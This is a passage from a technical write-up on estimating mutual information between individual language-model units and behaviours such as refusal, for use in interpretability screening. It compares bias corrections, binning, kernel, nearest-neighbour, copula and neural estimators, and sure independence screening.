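Mutual information is the entropy of the bins plus the entropy of the labels minus the entropy of the two together. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three errors. The bins have $r$ categories, the labels $s$ and the pairs $rs$, so the bias is

$$-\frac{r-1}{2n}-\frac{s-1}{2n}+\frac{rs-1}{2n}=\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

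The joint entropy has the most categories, so it is underestimated the most. Because the formula subtracts it, the mutual information estimate comes out too high. Dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts nats to bits.

With ten bins and a binary label, the bias is 0.032 bits at $n=200$ and 0.0032 bits at $n=2{,}000$. The bias at $n=200$ is large compared with many real effects. For example, a unit that is informative about the label only above its 99th percentile may carry about 0.01 bits, a third of the average estimate for a unit unrelated to the label at that sample size.

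The formula is the leading term of an expansion and holds when every cell of the table has many examples. In a simulation with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that the bias became negligible at about 32 trials per response for each stimulus. At that ratio, a screen with ten bins would need about 320 examples of each label, but a behaviour that occurs in 1% of 2,000 examples provides only 20 positive ones.

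### The link to the G-test

The plug-in estimate is also a standard test of independence on a different scale. The G-test compares each observed count $O$ in a table with the count $E$ expected if rows and columns were independent:

$$G=2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

Here $O$ is $n_{ij}$ and $E$ is $b_i m_j/n$, so $G$ equals $2n$ times the plug-in estimate in nats. If the unit and the behaviour are independent, $G$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(r-1)(s-1)$ degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and dividing it by $2n$ gives the bias formula again. Bâ checked this on simulated tables with two rows and two columns, where $G$ should have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The simulated mean and variance were 1.05 and 2.10 with 50 examples, and 1.00 and 2.00 with 500.

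For the refusal table above, $G$ is 32.9. With three degrees of freedom, $G$ would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time, so the unit is very probably related to refusal. The useless unit's $G$ is 4.3, which is below this cutoff. With ten bins, the 5% cutoff is 16.9, which corresponds to 0.061 bits at $n=200$ and 0.0061 bits at $n=2{,}000$. These cutoffs are for a single unit chosen in advance, and screening many thousands of units requires much stricter ones.

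Subtracting the bias, $(r-1)(s-1)$, from $G$ doesn't improve this test, because the cutoff has to fall by the same amount and the same units pass.

### When the bias changes the ranking

In screening, ranking the units correctly matters more than estimating their exact mutual information. If every unit has the same number of occupied bins and the same number of examples, the leading bias is the same for all of them and does not affect their ranking. Two uninformative units then also have the same spread of chance scores, so each is equally likely to rank higher. Equal-frequency bins satisfy this condition automatically for units without repeated values.

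Some published results depend only on how estimates compare with one another. Knauer and Rodner convert each neuron's estimate into the share of neurons that score at least as high, so adding a constant to every estimate wouldn't change their results. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses only five samples to estimate the entropy of a model's answers at each step of its reasoning. Its results depend on whether entropy falls from one step to the next. A bias correction could shift each estimate by up to 0.4 nats, but it wouldn't have reversed any of those comparisons.

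The argument fails when units occupy different numbers of bins. At $n=200$, a latent with an "on" and an "off" bin has a bias of 0.004 bits, while a neuron with ten bins has a bias of 0.032 bits. A neuron with no real mutual information would on average outscore a latent with 0.02 bits. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance*, show that a difference of one category can matter. They simulated two variables, one with two categories and one with three, that were both unrelated to a binary label. On 100 data points, the three-category variable scored higher 70% of the time. Their score was Gini gain, which decision trees use to choose variables, but plug-in mutual information is also biased toward variables with more categories. Unequal sample sizes also make the bias differ between units, for example if a screen scores each latent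 only on the examples where it fires.

Subtracting each unit's expected chance score only partly corrects for differences in bin count, because chance scores also vary more for units with more bins. Among units with no link to the behaviour at $n=200$, the chi-squared approximation predicts that about 1 in 2,000 with two bins still scores above 0.04 bits after the subtraction, compared with about 1 in 60 with ten bins. Since a screen keeps only the highest-scoring units, those with ten bins would still displace units with fewer bins.

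Romano and colleagues therefore also divide by the standard deviation of the chance scores. In random forests, which combine many decision trees, this raised AUC on 11 of 19 datasets and lowered it on three. On an HIV dataset with 355 samples and some variables with as many as 21 categories, AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89. When the dependence is real, however, the standardised score has the opposite fault. Of two equally informative variables, it ranks the one with fewer categories or more data higher, because the evidence for that one is stronger. Romano and colleagues conclude that no single adjustment ranks fairly in every case and recommend checking how the ranking changes under several. For a screen that mixes neurons and latents, ranking each group separately is probably safest.

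### Corrections and where they fail

Corrections matter most when a researcher wants to know the amount of information itself, or compares units, behaviours or datasets with different numbers of bins or examples. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts $(r-1)(s-1)/(2n)$, where $r$ is the number of occupied bins. For the refusal table, it lowers the estimate from 0.119 to 0.108 bits. Bâ recommends the correction when there are 200 examples or fewer and finds that it makes little difference when there are 500 or more, but those simulations used small tables.

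The Panzeri–Treves correction allows for bins that can't occur with one of the labels. If $R_1$ bins are possible with the behaviour, $R_0$ without it and $R$ overall, the bias is

$$\frac{R_1+R_0-R-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

When every bin is possible with both labels, this reduces to $(r-1)/(2n)$. But a bin may have no examples of the behaviour by chance. With 20 examples of the behaviour and ten equally likely bins, about one bin will have none. Panzeri and Treves use a Bayesian procedure to estimate how many bins are really possible. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) typically applies this correction to its plug-in estimates.

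Researchers can also measure the bias by shuffling. They randomly reassign the labels to examples and recompute the estimate many times, then subtract the average of these shuffled estimates from the original. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) does this to put text and measurements of atoms on a common scale. Shuffling needs no formula and works with sparse units and small counts, but it takes many times more computation. If all units have equal-frequency bins and no repeated values, the same set of shuffles can be used for all of them, since their tables have the same row and column totals.

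Shuffling measures the bias for a unit that carries no information about the label, which differs slightly from the bias for an informative unit. If a unit predicts the label perfectly, the plug-in estimate equals the estimated entropy of the label, which is slightly too low, and subtracting the shuffled average lowers it further. The error is harmless here, at about 0.003 bits out of a possible 1 bit with ten bins and 2,000 examples of a balanced behaviour.

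Ince and colleagues also describe quadratic extrapolation, which computes the estimate on the full data, two halves and four quarters, then fits a curve in $1/n$ to project the value for an infinite sample. They warn that corrections add variance, which makes a real dependence harder to detect. Bâ proves that the simple formula adds no variance. The two claims are compatible because the formula subtracts a fixed number, whereas extrapolation and similar methods subtract an amount that varies with the sample.

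All of these methods need several examples per category. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested what happens without them. Its categories are patterns of active and inactive neurons across the layers of a network, and it measures how much the pattern reveals about the correct class of an input. It calls the number of observed patterns divided by the number of examples the occupancy. An occupancy near 1 means that almost every example has a pattern to itself. The average estimates, in bits, were:

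| Occupancy | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Grassberger | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Above 0.3 | 2.59 | −1.15 | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| Above 0.9 | 2.94 | −2.46 | 2.94 | 2.89 |

At low occupancy, the corrections are smaller than the variation between training runs. Above an occupancy of 0.3, Miller–Madow subtracts so much that the average estimate is negative. Mutual information can't be negative, so this error is easy to notice. Grassberger's method corrects each entropy separately for small counts, and Chao–Shen also estimates the probability of unseen categories. Above 0.9, both give plausible values close to the entropy of the labels, which is the highest value possible. When nearly every example has its own pattern, there are almost as many patterns as pairs of pattern and label, so the corrections to their entropies nearly cancel.

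Even at a moderate occupancy, a high estimate isn't evidence that a network has learned the classes. When the researchers trained wide networks on shuffled labels, the occupancy was about 0.25, and the networks classified 15.9% of test examples correctly in a task with several classes. The estimate was still 2.43 bits, compared with 2.54 bits for properly trained networks and a maximum of 2.64. Inputs of the same class lay close together in this dataset, so dividing the inputs finely gave information about the class whether or not the network had learned it. The least accurate estimates also varied least between training runs, so low variation wasn't evidence of accuracy.

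Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information Between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, explain why data with almost as many categories as examples are uninformative. A category with one example always seems to predict its label perfectly, so it is no evidence of dependence. Evidence comes only from categories with two or more examples, whose labels can agree or disagree. Their Bayesian estimator uses these repeats within a category and has little bias even when they are few, as long as the label itself is well sampled. They designed it for categories that can't sensibly be merged, but neighbouring activations of a single unit can be merged, so a researcher short of data can use fewer bins.

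When single units are screened, occupancy is normally far too low to cause this problem. With ten bins, it is 0.05 for 200 examples and 0.005 for 2,000. The problem returns when several units are scored together. Three units with ten bins each have 1,000 joint bins, and with 2,000 examples the formula gives a bias of 0.36 bits. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that even for neurons with only two states, the plug-in entropy from 1,000 samples became inaccurate at about eight neurons. It then levelled off at about 10 bits, the logarithm of the sample size, while the true entropy kept growing.

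Correction can also make a ranking less accurate when many bins are occupied. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* compared its measure with estimates from binning all the neurons of a layer jointly, across 15 networks trained to recognise digits. The uncorrected estimates correlated with the measure at about 0.83 with both 16 and 30 bins per neuron. After the Miller–Madow correction, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.89, respectively, because the number of occupied bins differed between networks and the correction dominated the estimates.

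### How many bins to use

More bins capture finer detail but increase the bias and spread of chance scores. This trade-off matters most for behaviours that depend on extreme activations, where Tigges and colleagues found most of a neuron's influence. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 90% of examples when a unit is in the top 3% of its activations, and in 10% otherwise. The behaviour then occurs in 12.4% of all examples, so its label has an entropy of 0.541 bits. A bin covering exactly the top 3% reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, which gives the full mutual information of 0.072 bits.

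Ten equal-frequency bins mix that 3% with the next 7%. The behaviour's rate in the top bin is then 34%, and the table shows only 0.026 bits, a little over a third of the true value. More data won't recover the rest, because the loss comes from the cut point. The table below gives the results for other bins, with the mean and standard deviation of a useless unit's score at $n=2{,}000$, by the chi-squared approximation:

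| Bins | Information shown | Mean chance score | Spread of chance scores | Information ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal-frequency | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 17 |
| 20 equal-frequency | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.0022 | 21 |
| 33 equal-frequency | 0.071 | 0.012 | 0.0029 | 25 |
| 100 equal-frequency | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.0051 | 14 |
| 10, with the outer two cut at the 3rd and 97th percentiles | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.0017 | 42 |

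The last column shows how far the unit stands out from chance. It rises up to about 33 bins, which happen to match the 3%, and then falls, because going to 100 bins adds noise and almost no information. The last row scores much higher than the other rows, with only 12 bins in total. Its cuts are at the same percentiles for every unit, so the leading bias is still the same for all of them. But the researcher has to choose the cuts before looking at the labels, and the signal from a behaviour that depended only on the top 0.5% would again be diluted.

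Forcing sparse latents into equal-frequency bins causes a similar dilution. Heller, Heller and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables*, break ties at random in their software, which would spread a latent's zeros over many bins. This keeps the bias the same for every unit. But if a latent fires on 3% of examples, with the same behaviour rates as above, the estimate from ten bins would again be 0.026 bits, compared with 0.072 bits if zero had its own bin.

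Fewer bins work better when the relation between a unit and a behaviour is simple. If the behaviour occurs in 60% of examples above the unit's median activation and 40% of those below it, two bins capture the full 0.029 bits of mutual information. With 200 examples, that is 5.7 times the standard deviation of chance scores for two bins, but only 1.9 times the standard deviation for ten.

Heller and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 500 examples. Their test tried every possible position for the cut points and kept the best. Three bins worked best for telling a bell curve from one with a single narrow extra peak. Two other pairs of distributions, which differed in more places, needed 10 and 34 bins. With three bins, the test's power (its chance of detecting the difference) was 20% and 58% lower for those pairs than the best achievable.

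Their solution is to try many numbers of bins, compute a p-value for each (the probability of getting a score at least that high by chance) and take the smallest. The smallest of many p-values is low even for a unit with no link to the behaviour, so they compare it with the smallest p-values they get after randomly reassigning the labels. In the three simulations, this method had a power of 79% to 83%, compared with 86% to 89% for the ideal number of bins, which a researcher wouldn't know. Because the method uses only the order of the activations, one table of chance results works for every unit with the same number of examples.

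For each unit, the number of steps this method takes grows with the cube of the number of examples if it keeps the best cut points, and with the square if it instead adds up the scores over all possible cut points. With 2,000 examples and half a million units, even the faster version takes about two trillion steps, so the method is better suited to a shortlist of units than to the first pass over a large model. The faster version can also be used to estimate mutual information, by averaging the plug-in estimates over all possible cut points. This average approaches the true value as the data grow, provided the number of bins also grows, but more slowly than the number of examples.

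## Kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimators

Binning treats two nearly equal activations as different if a cut point falls between them, and two quite different ones as the same if none does. Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators avoid cut points by using the distances between activations. Both still have a setting that trades detail against noise and need special treatment for units that are often exactly zero.

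### The kernel method

For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, the kernel method has three steps:

1. Estimate the density of the unit's activations separately for examples with the behaviour ($y=1$) and without it ($y=0$). To do this, place a small bump on each of the $n_y$ activations with label $y$ and average the bumps:

$$\hat f_y(x)=\frac{1}{n_y h}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}K\Big(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\Big)$$

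2. Mix the two densities in proportion to how common each label is:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{n_1}{n}\hat f_1(x)+\frac{n_0}{n}\hat f_0(x)$$

3. Average the log ratio of the two over all examples:

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\hat f_{y_i}(x_i)}{\hat f(x_i)}$$

The bump $K$ is usually a standard bell curve, and its width $h$ is the bandwidth. The usual rule sets $h=1.06\,s\,n_y^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations. This is close to ideal if the activations follow a bell curve. Bernard Silverman's more cautious version replaces 1.06 with 0.9, and replaces $s$ with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) divided by 1.34 if that is smaller.

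In step 3, the density at $x_i$ includes the bump centred on $x_i$ itself, which inflates the mutual information estimate. If the bandwidth is extremely narrow, no other bump reaches $x_i$, and the ratio is $n/n_{y_i}$ for every example. The estimate then equals the entropy of the label, the highest possible value, even for a useless unit. For a useless unit with evenly spread activations and 100 examples of each label, the usual bandwidth rule gives an average score of roughly 0.015 bits, about half the score from ten bins. A bandwidth one tenth as wide gives roughly 0.15 bits.

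The leave-one-out version scores each example without its own kernel. A unit with no information about the label then scores slightly below zero on average, because each label is predicted only from the other examples. If an activation is isolated and the nearest kernels belong to the other label, the ratio is almost zero and its logarithm is a large negative number, so the researcher needs to set a lower limit on the ratio.

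Too wide a bandwidth has the opposite effect. Both densities flatten towards the same broad curve, so their ratio approaches 1 everywhere and the estimate approaches zero. *Estimation of time-delayed mutual information and bias* (Albers and Hripcsak, 2011) points out that in small samples histograms tend to have sharp peaks, while kernel estimates tend to be too flat. A large gap between the histogram and kernel estimates at a similar resolution is therefore a sign of too little data.

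### One bandwidth rule for units of different shapes

Because a screen applies the same rule to every unit, it can rank them in the wrong order. A screen might use 2,000 examples, half of them with the behaviour, and one bandwidth for both labels. For the unit in the earlier example, with a threshold at the median, the mutual information with the label is 0.28 bits and the kernel estimate is about 0.25.

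The second unit resembles the one that equal-width bins handled poorly. A threshold at its median predicts the behaviour perfectly, so its mutual information with the behaviour is 1 bit. Of its activations, 2% are near 30 and the rest are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The large activations raise the standard deviation to 4.1, so the usual rule gives a bandwidth of 0.96, almost the whole range of the other 98%. The estimate is then only about 0.1 bits, so this unit ranks below the weaker one. Silverman's version of the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.075 and an estimate of about 0.9 bits.

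Researchers can also replace activations with their ranks before smoothing. All units without repeated values then have the same distribution, so one bandwidth covers the same share of the data for each. This is much like using equal-frequency bins with soft edges and, as with wide bins, a wide bandwidth still dilutes an effect confined to the top 3% of activations.

The kernel method is also slow. Computed directly, it compares every pair of examples, which makes 4 million comparisons per unit with 2,000 examples.

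### Units with many exact zeros

A rectified neuron or sparse autoencoder latent has a point mass at zero, meaning that it is exactly zero with positive probability. No density exists there, because it would have to be infinitely high. A kernel estimate still gives a finite height, which depends on the bandwidth.

Suppose a latent is zero on 60% of 1,000 examples with the behaviour and 90% of 1,000 without it, and is otherwise about 5. Whether the latent is on carries 0.09 bits of information about the behaviour. Because the latent is on more often when the behaviour occurs, its standard deviation is larger there, and the usual rule sets a kernel bandwidth of 0.67 with the behaviour and 0.41 without it. A wider kernel has a lower peak, so the density at zero is reduced more for examples with the behaviour. The behaviour occurs in 40% of the examples where the latent is zero, but the estimated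 densities imply 29%, and the information estimate falls to about 0.06 bits.

A shared bandwidth fixes this case, but it blurs weak positive activations into the zeros. Silverman's rule fails if at least three quarters of the activations are zero, because the interquartile range, and therefore the bandwidth, is then zero.

The remedy is to separate whether the unit is on from how strongly it is on. Let $A$ be 1 when the activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. Then

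$$I(X;Y)=I(A;Y)+\Pr(A=1)\,I(X;Y\mid A=1)$$

The first term comes from a two-by-two table of counts. The second needs a continuous estimator, applied only to the examples where the unit is on. The equation is exact because $A$ depends only on $X$, and $X$ is always zero when the unit is off.

Bernada, Samieri and Nuel (2026), in *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables*, tested a similar split for pairs of medical measurements that both contain many zeros. They simulated samples of 200, 800 and 3,200 observations, 500 times each. When zeros were a separate state, the split brought the typical estimate closer to the truth at every sample size and for all four estimators. It helped less when zeros replaced values below a detection limit and the two measurements were weakly related. In one such case with 200 observations, the split raised a nearest-neighbour estimator's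 bias from 0.015 to 0.017. Their formula for two variables omits the information that the size of one gives about whether the other is zero, but this omission does not arise when one variable is a binary label.

For a rarely active latent, the second term adds little, and nearly all of the score comes from the on-off table. If the latent is on in 3% of examples, the term can't exceed 0.03 bits, and a researcher with 2,000 examples has only 60 activations to estimate it from. For a rectified neuron that is on half the time, the term can be as large as 0.5 bits.

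### Nearest neighbours with two continuous variables

Nearest-neighbour estimators replace the fixed bandwidth with a fixed number of neighbours, $k$. The nearest $k$ are close by where activations are dense, so the estimate resolves fine detail there and averages over a wider range where activations are sparse.

The standard version is by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It applies to two continuous variables, so a screen could use it if the behaviour had a graded score, such as the probability that the model gives to a refusal. The first of their two closely related formulas works as follows:

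1. Rescale the activations and the behaviour scores to the same spread. Define the distance between two examples as the larger of their difference in activation and their difference in score.
2. For each example, find the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour. Count the other examples whose activation is closer than this ($m_x$) and those whose score is closer ($m_y$).
3. Average over the $n$ examples:

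$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(n)-\big\langle\psi(m_x+1)+\psi(m_y+1)\big\rangle\ \text{nats}$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function. For whole numbers $m$, $\psi(m)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{m-1}-0.577$, which is close to $\ln m$ when $m$ is large. If the unit and the score are strongly related, examples with similar activations also have similar scores. Few examples are then close in activation but not in score, or the reverse, so the counts are small and the estimate is high.

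The method uses one distance to estimate all three entropies, so their errors largely cancel when the estimates are combined. Estimating each entropy separately would use a different distance for each, and the errors would not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues had no proof, but in their simulations the estimate averaged zero whenever the variables were independent, which is a clear advantage over the plug-in estimate.

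*Estimating mutual information* (2004) recommends using 2 to 4 neighbours ($k$) to measure mutual information. For testing whether two variables are related, it recommends a much larger $k$, up to half the sample, because this reduces noise. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) compares a large $k$ to a small number of bins, since both hide fine detail.

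### Ross's estimator for a binary label

With a binary label, the distance between two scores is either zero or one, and the nearest neighbour in score is not well defined. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, solved this by measuring distance only in the continuous variable:

1. For each example $i$, find the $k$th nearest activation among examples with the same label.
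2. Count all examples, of either label, that are at least as close. Include the $k$th neighbour but not the example itself, and call this number $m_i$.
3. Average over all examples, with $n_{y_i}$ as the number that share the label of example $i$:

$$\hat I=\psi(n)+\psi(k)-\big\langle\psi(n_{y_i})\big\rangle-\big\langle\psi(m_i)\big\rangle\ \text{nats}$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the behaviour occurs in half of a large sample. If an example's three nearest neighbours all share its label, $m_i$ is 3 and the example contributes 1 bit. If one example with the other label is closer than the third same-label neighbour, $m_i$ is 4 and the contribution is 0.52 bits. With two such examples it is 0.16 bits, and with three it is −0.13 bits. For a unit unrelated to the behaviour, these contributions average zero.

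Ross compared the nearest-neighbour estimator with plug-in estimates from equal-frequency bins on two simulated distributions. With 10,000 examples from each, the best bin size was about 100 examples for one distribution and about 600 for the other, although both had the same label frequencies. No single bin size beat the nearest-neighbour estimator on both, and a $k$ of 3 worked well throughout.

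That comparison was about measuring large mutual information accurately. A screen has to find weak dependence among many useless units, so low noise matters more. If we treat the counts $m_i$ as independent, a useless unit's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.014 bits with 2,000 examples and a $k$ of 3. For ten equal-frequency bins, the standard deviation is 0.0015 bits. The earlier example, in which a behaviour depends on a unit's top 3% of activations, had 0.072 bits, or about five of the larger standard deviations. With bins cut at the 3rd and 97th percentiles, the same unit was 42 standard deviations from chance. A $k$ of 20 would reduce the estimator's standard deviation to roughly 0.005 bits and still resolve the top 3%, which contains 60 examples. Ross's estimator therefore probably works better for screening with a larger $k$ than Ross recommends.

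### Handling ties

Exact zeros are a problem here too, because the distance between them is zero. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, notes that duplicates make a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy infinitely negative, which is the correct value for a point mass. Ross's formula gives a finite but absurd answer. If a latent is zero on 1,900 of 2,000 examples, each zero's third neighbour is at distance zero, but $m_i$ is 1,899. With a balanced label, every zero contributes about −8.6 bits.

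Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding random noise of about $10^{-10}$ to the data. The nearest neighbours of a zero are then other zeros in random order, so their labels still reflect how common the behaviour is when the latent is off. But the estimate uses only a few random neighbours out of 1,899, which makes it unnecessarily noisy. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, instead increase $k$ at tied points to the number of ties, so the estimate uses all of them. In earlier simulations that Bernada and colleagues cite, adding noise was also less accurate than using estimators built for such data. For sparse latents, it is simpler to handle the on-off part separately.

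Strong skew can cause problems even when no values are tied. On one very skewed distribution, the method of Kraskov and colleagues failed on the raw values but gave excellent results on the logarithms of those values. Ranks also work if a little noise is added so that they are not evenly spaced.

### Gaussian-copula estimation

A copula describes how two variables depend on each other once their individual shapes have been removed. Gaussian-copula estimation replaces each activation with its rank, converts the ranks into values that follow a bell curve, and does the same for the other variable. It then assumes that the two are jointly Gaussian. In that case their mutual information depends only on their correlation $r$:

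$$\hat I=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$$

The calculation is quick and requires no tuning. Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, use it to screen neurons in mice.

For two continuous variables, the estimate detects only an overall rising or falling trend. Like ordinary correlation, it misses U-shaped relationships, but outliers and curvature in the trend affect it less.

A binary label changes this. Only the activations are converted, and the method compares their overall variance $s^2$ with their variances $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ with and without the behaviour:

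$$\hat I=\tfrac12\Big[\log_2 s^2-\frac{n_1}{n}\log_2 s_1^2-\frac{n_0}{n}\log_2 s_0^2\Big]$$

A difference in means raises $s^2$ above the other two variances, which raises the estimate. A difference in spread also raises the estimate, even if the means are equal. For the earlier unit, whose spread doubles when the behaviour occurs, the estimate is 0.11 bits, close to the true 0.13. The estimate also detects a U-shaped link. If activations follow a bell curve and the behaviour has a probability of 0.8 in the outer half and 0.2 in the inner half, the estimate is 0.11 bits, well below the true 0.28.

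These estimates are low but have little noise, because they depend only on differences in mean and spread. With 2,000 examples, the scores of a useless unit have a standard deviation of about 0.0007 bits. For the unit that matters only in its top 3%, the estimate is 0.038 bits, about half the true value but more than 50 standard deviations from chance. No binning of the same unit gave an estimate that far from chance. The method would still miss a unit whose converted activations have the same mean and spread with and without the behaviour, even if the two distributions differ greatly in other ways. It also needs activations with few ties.

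### Accuracy and cost in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks compare nearest-neighbour methods with neural estimators, which train a network to measure dependence. The best-known neural estimator, MINE, trains a critic $T(x,y)$ to give high values to real pairs and low values to pairs matched at random. It uses the inequality

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

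and trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. InfoNCE trains a critic to pick the real partner from a set of random ones, and MINDE uses diffusion models.

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, took a different approach. They trained one network on 625,000 simulated datasets with known mutual information, so that it predicts the value for a new dataset in a single pass. Their tests used 10 to 500 samples in 2 to 32 dimensions. The table gives each method's median squared error on distribution families that MIST had not seen in training, and its average time per estimate:

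| Method | Error, 10–100 samples | Error, 300–500 samples | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 1.3 | 0.16 | 0.00055 |
| Kraskov and colleagues | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.021 |
| InfoNCE | 88 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| MINE | 240 | 21 | 2.75 |
| MINDE | 9.0 | 3.5 | 123 |

At these speeds, scoring the 524,288 neurons of the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues used would take about five minutes with MIST, three hours with the method of Kraskov and colleagues, 17 days with MINE, and two years with MINDE.

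The errors are less informative about screening than the times. True mutual information in these tests went as high as 40, whereas mutual information with a binary label can't exceed 1 bit, and most of the tests had many dimensions. Gritsai and colleagues also warn that discrete distributions may be difficult for MIST, which was trained only on continuous ones. In their closest test to screening, they scored 32 features one at a time to find the two that affected an outcome. MIST did better than MINE and the method of Kraskov and colleagues, most clearly in the smallest samples. But the outcome was a sum of the two features plus noise, so ordinary correlation would have suited the task too.

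Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found no method that was best everywhere. Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few dimensions, low mutual information and small samples, which are the conditions of a screen. With one dimension per variable, InfoNCE had an average error of about 3 nats at 100 samples and 1.1 at 10,000. Those averages include cases with true values of up to 10 nats, and critic-based methods stayed accurate with 500 samples when the true value was low. The method of Kraskov and colleagues did best in this benchmark with a $k$ of 1. This is compatible with using a larger $k$ in screening, because too large a $k$ mainly harms estimates of strong dependence.

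### Why neural estimators add little for one unit

Neural estimators exist because older methods need too much data in high dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) illustrate this with a case where the finest detail that matters is a tenth of a variable's range. The number of samples must then be much larger than 10 for one dimension, but much larger than ten billion for ten. They note that nearest-neighbour methods already perform well at around ten dimensions, so neural estimators must be shown to be useful at a hundred or more.

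A single unit's activation is one-dimensional, so with a binary label the ideal critic is a pair of curves showing how typical each activation is of each label. Ten bins or a kernel estimate can approximate these curves. A neural estimator would need a separate network trained for every unit, and Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that its accuracy depends on the size of the dataset and on settings such as when to stop training. Differences between units' scores could then partly reflect differences in training. Neural estimators make more sense for measuring how much information a whole layer carries about a behaviour.

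For single units, the choice depends mainly on whether the behaviour has a binary label and whether the unit is often exactly zero:

| Estimator | Tuning choice | Typical error | Suitable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Bandwidth | Too high if narrow, too low if wide; can reorder units of different shapes | Gated neurons and directions, ideally after converting to ranks |
| On-off split plus a continuous estimator | That of the continuous estimator | Noisy second term if the unit is rarely on | Rectified neurons and autoencoder latents |
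| Kraskov and colleagues | Number of neighbours | Noisy if $k$ is small, misses detail if large | Units without ties, when the behaviour has a graded score |
| Ross | Number of neighbours | Little bias, but noisy if $k$ is small | Units without ties, when the label is binary |
| Gaussian copula, graded score | None | Misses U-shapes | Units without ties and with a rising or falling relation |
| Gaussian copula, binary label | None | Too low for complex shapes, but little noise | Gated neurons and directions, as a fast first pass |
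| Neural (MINE, InfoNCE, MINDE) | Network design and training | Varies with training; slow | Whole layers rather than single units |

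## Marginal screening and what its guarantee covers

Marginal screening scores each variable alone against the outcome and keeps the top scorers for closer study, with the researcher deciding how many to keep. Statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the kept set will include every relevant variable. Some of these conditions are doubtful in neural networks, and one fails when two units affect a behaviour only in combination.

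### Sure independence screening

The best-known method is by Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*. They had in mind problems such as classifying tumours from the activity of thousands of genes in tens or hundreds of patients. They assumed a linear model, $Y=\sum_j\beta_jX_j+\varepsilon$, in which only a few of the $p$ coefficients differ from zero. The method has three steps:

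1. Standardise each variable and compute its correlation with the outcome.
2. Keep the $d$ variables with the largest absolute correlations. Fan and Lv suggest $n/\ln n$ or $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of examples.
3. Fit a fuller model to the kept variables, such as a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

In a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 genes and 38 training patients, screening kept 20 genes, which is $2n/\ln n$ rounded down for $n = 38$. A penalised regression reduced these to 16, and the resulting classifier misclassified one of 34 new patients.

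With 2,000 examples, $n/\ln n$ is 263, or 0.05% of the 524,288 neurons in the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues used. The rule keeps fewer than $n$ variables because the third step fits a linear model, which has no unique solution when it has more coefficients than examples. The rule does not depend on how strong the signals are. Deng and Zhang (2022), in *Model-Free, Monotone Invariant and Computationally Efficient Feature Screening with Data-adaptive Threshold*, warn that it can keep too few variables in small samples and too many in large ones. Fan and Lv's simulations also suggest some caution. They call $n/\ln n$ safe, but the sizes they mention are larger, with 50 variables instead of 37 for 200 examples and about 500 instead of 119 for 800. A researcher who only wants a list of units to inspect can skip the third step and keep more.

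### The guarantee and its conditions

Let $\mathcal{M}_*$ be the set of relevant variables and $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ the kept set. A method has the sure screening property if

$$\Pr(\mathcal{M}_*\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal{M}})\to 1\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

Fan and Lv proved this for correlation under four conditions, in which $c_2$, $c_3$ and $c_4$ are positive constants:

- Every relevant variable has a minimum signal: $|\beta_j|\ge c_2n^{-\kappa}$ and $|\text{cov}(Y,X_j)|\ge c_3|\beta_j|$. The second part means that other variables can't cancel out its correlation with the outcome.
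- The number of variables doesn't grow too fast: $\ln p$ is at most of order $n^{\xi}$, with $\xi<1-2\kappa$.
- The variables are not too strongly correlated with one another: the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is at most $c_4n^{\tau}$, with $2\kappa+\tau<1$.
- The noise follows a bell curve, and so, roughly, do the variables.

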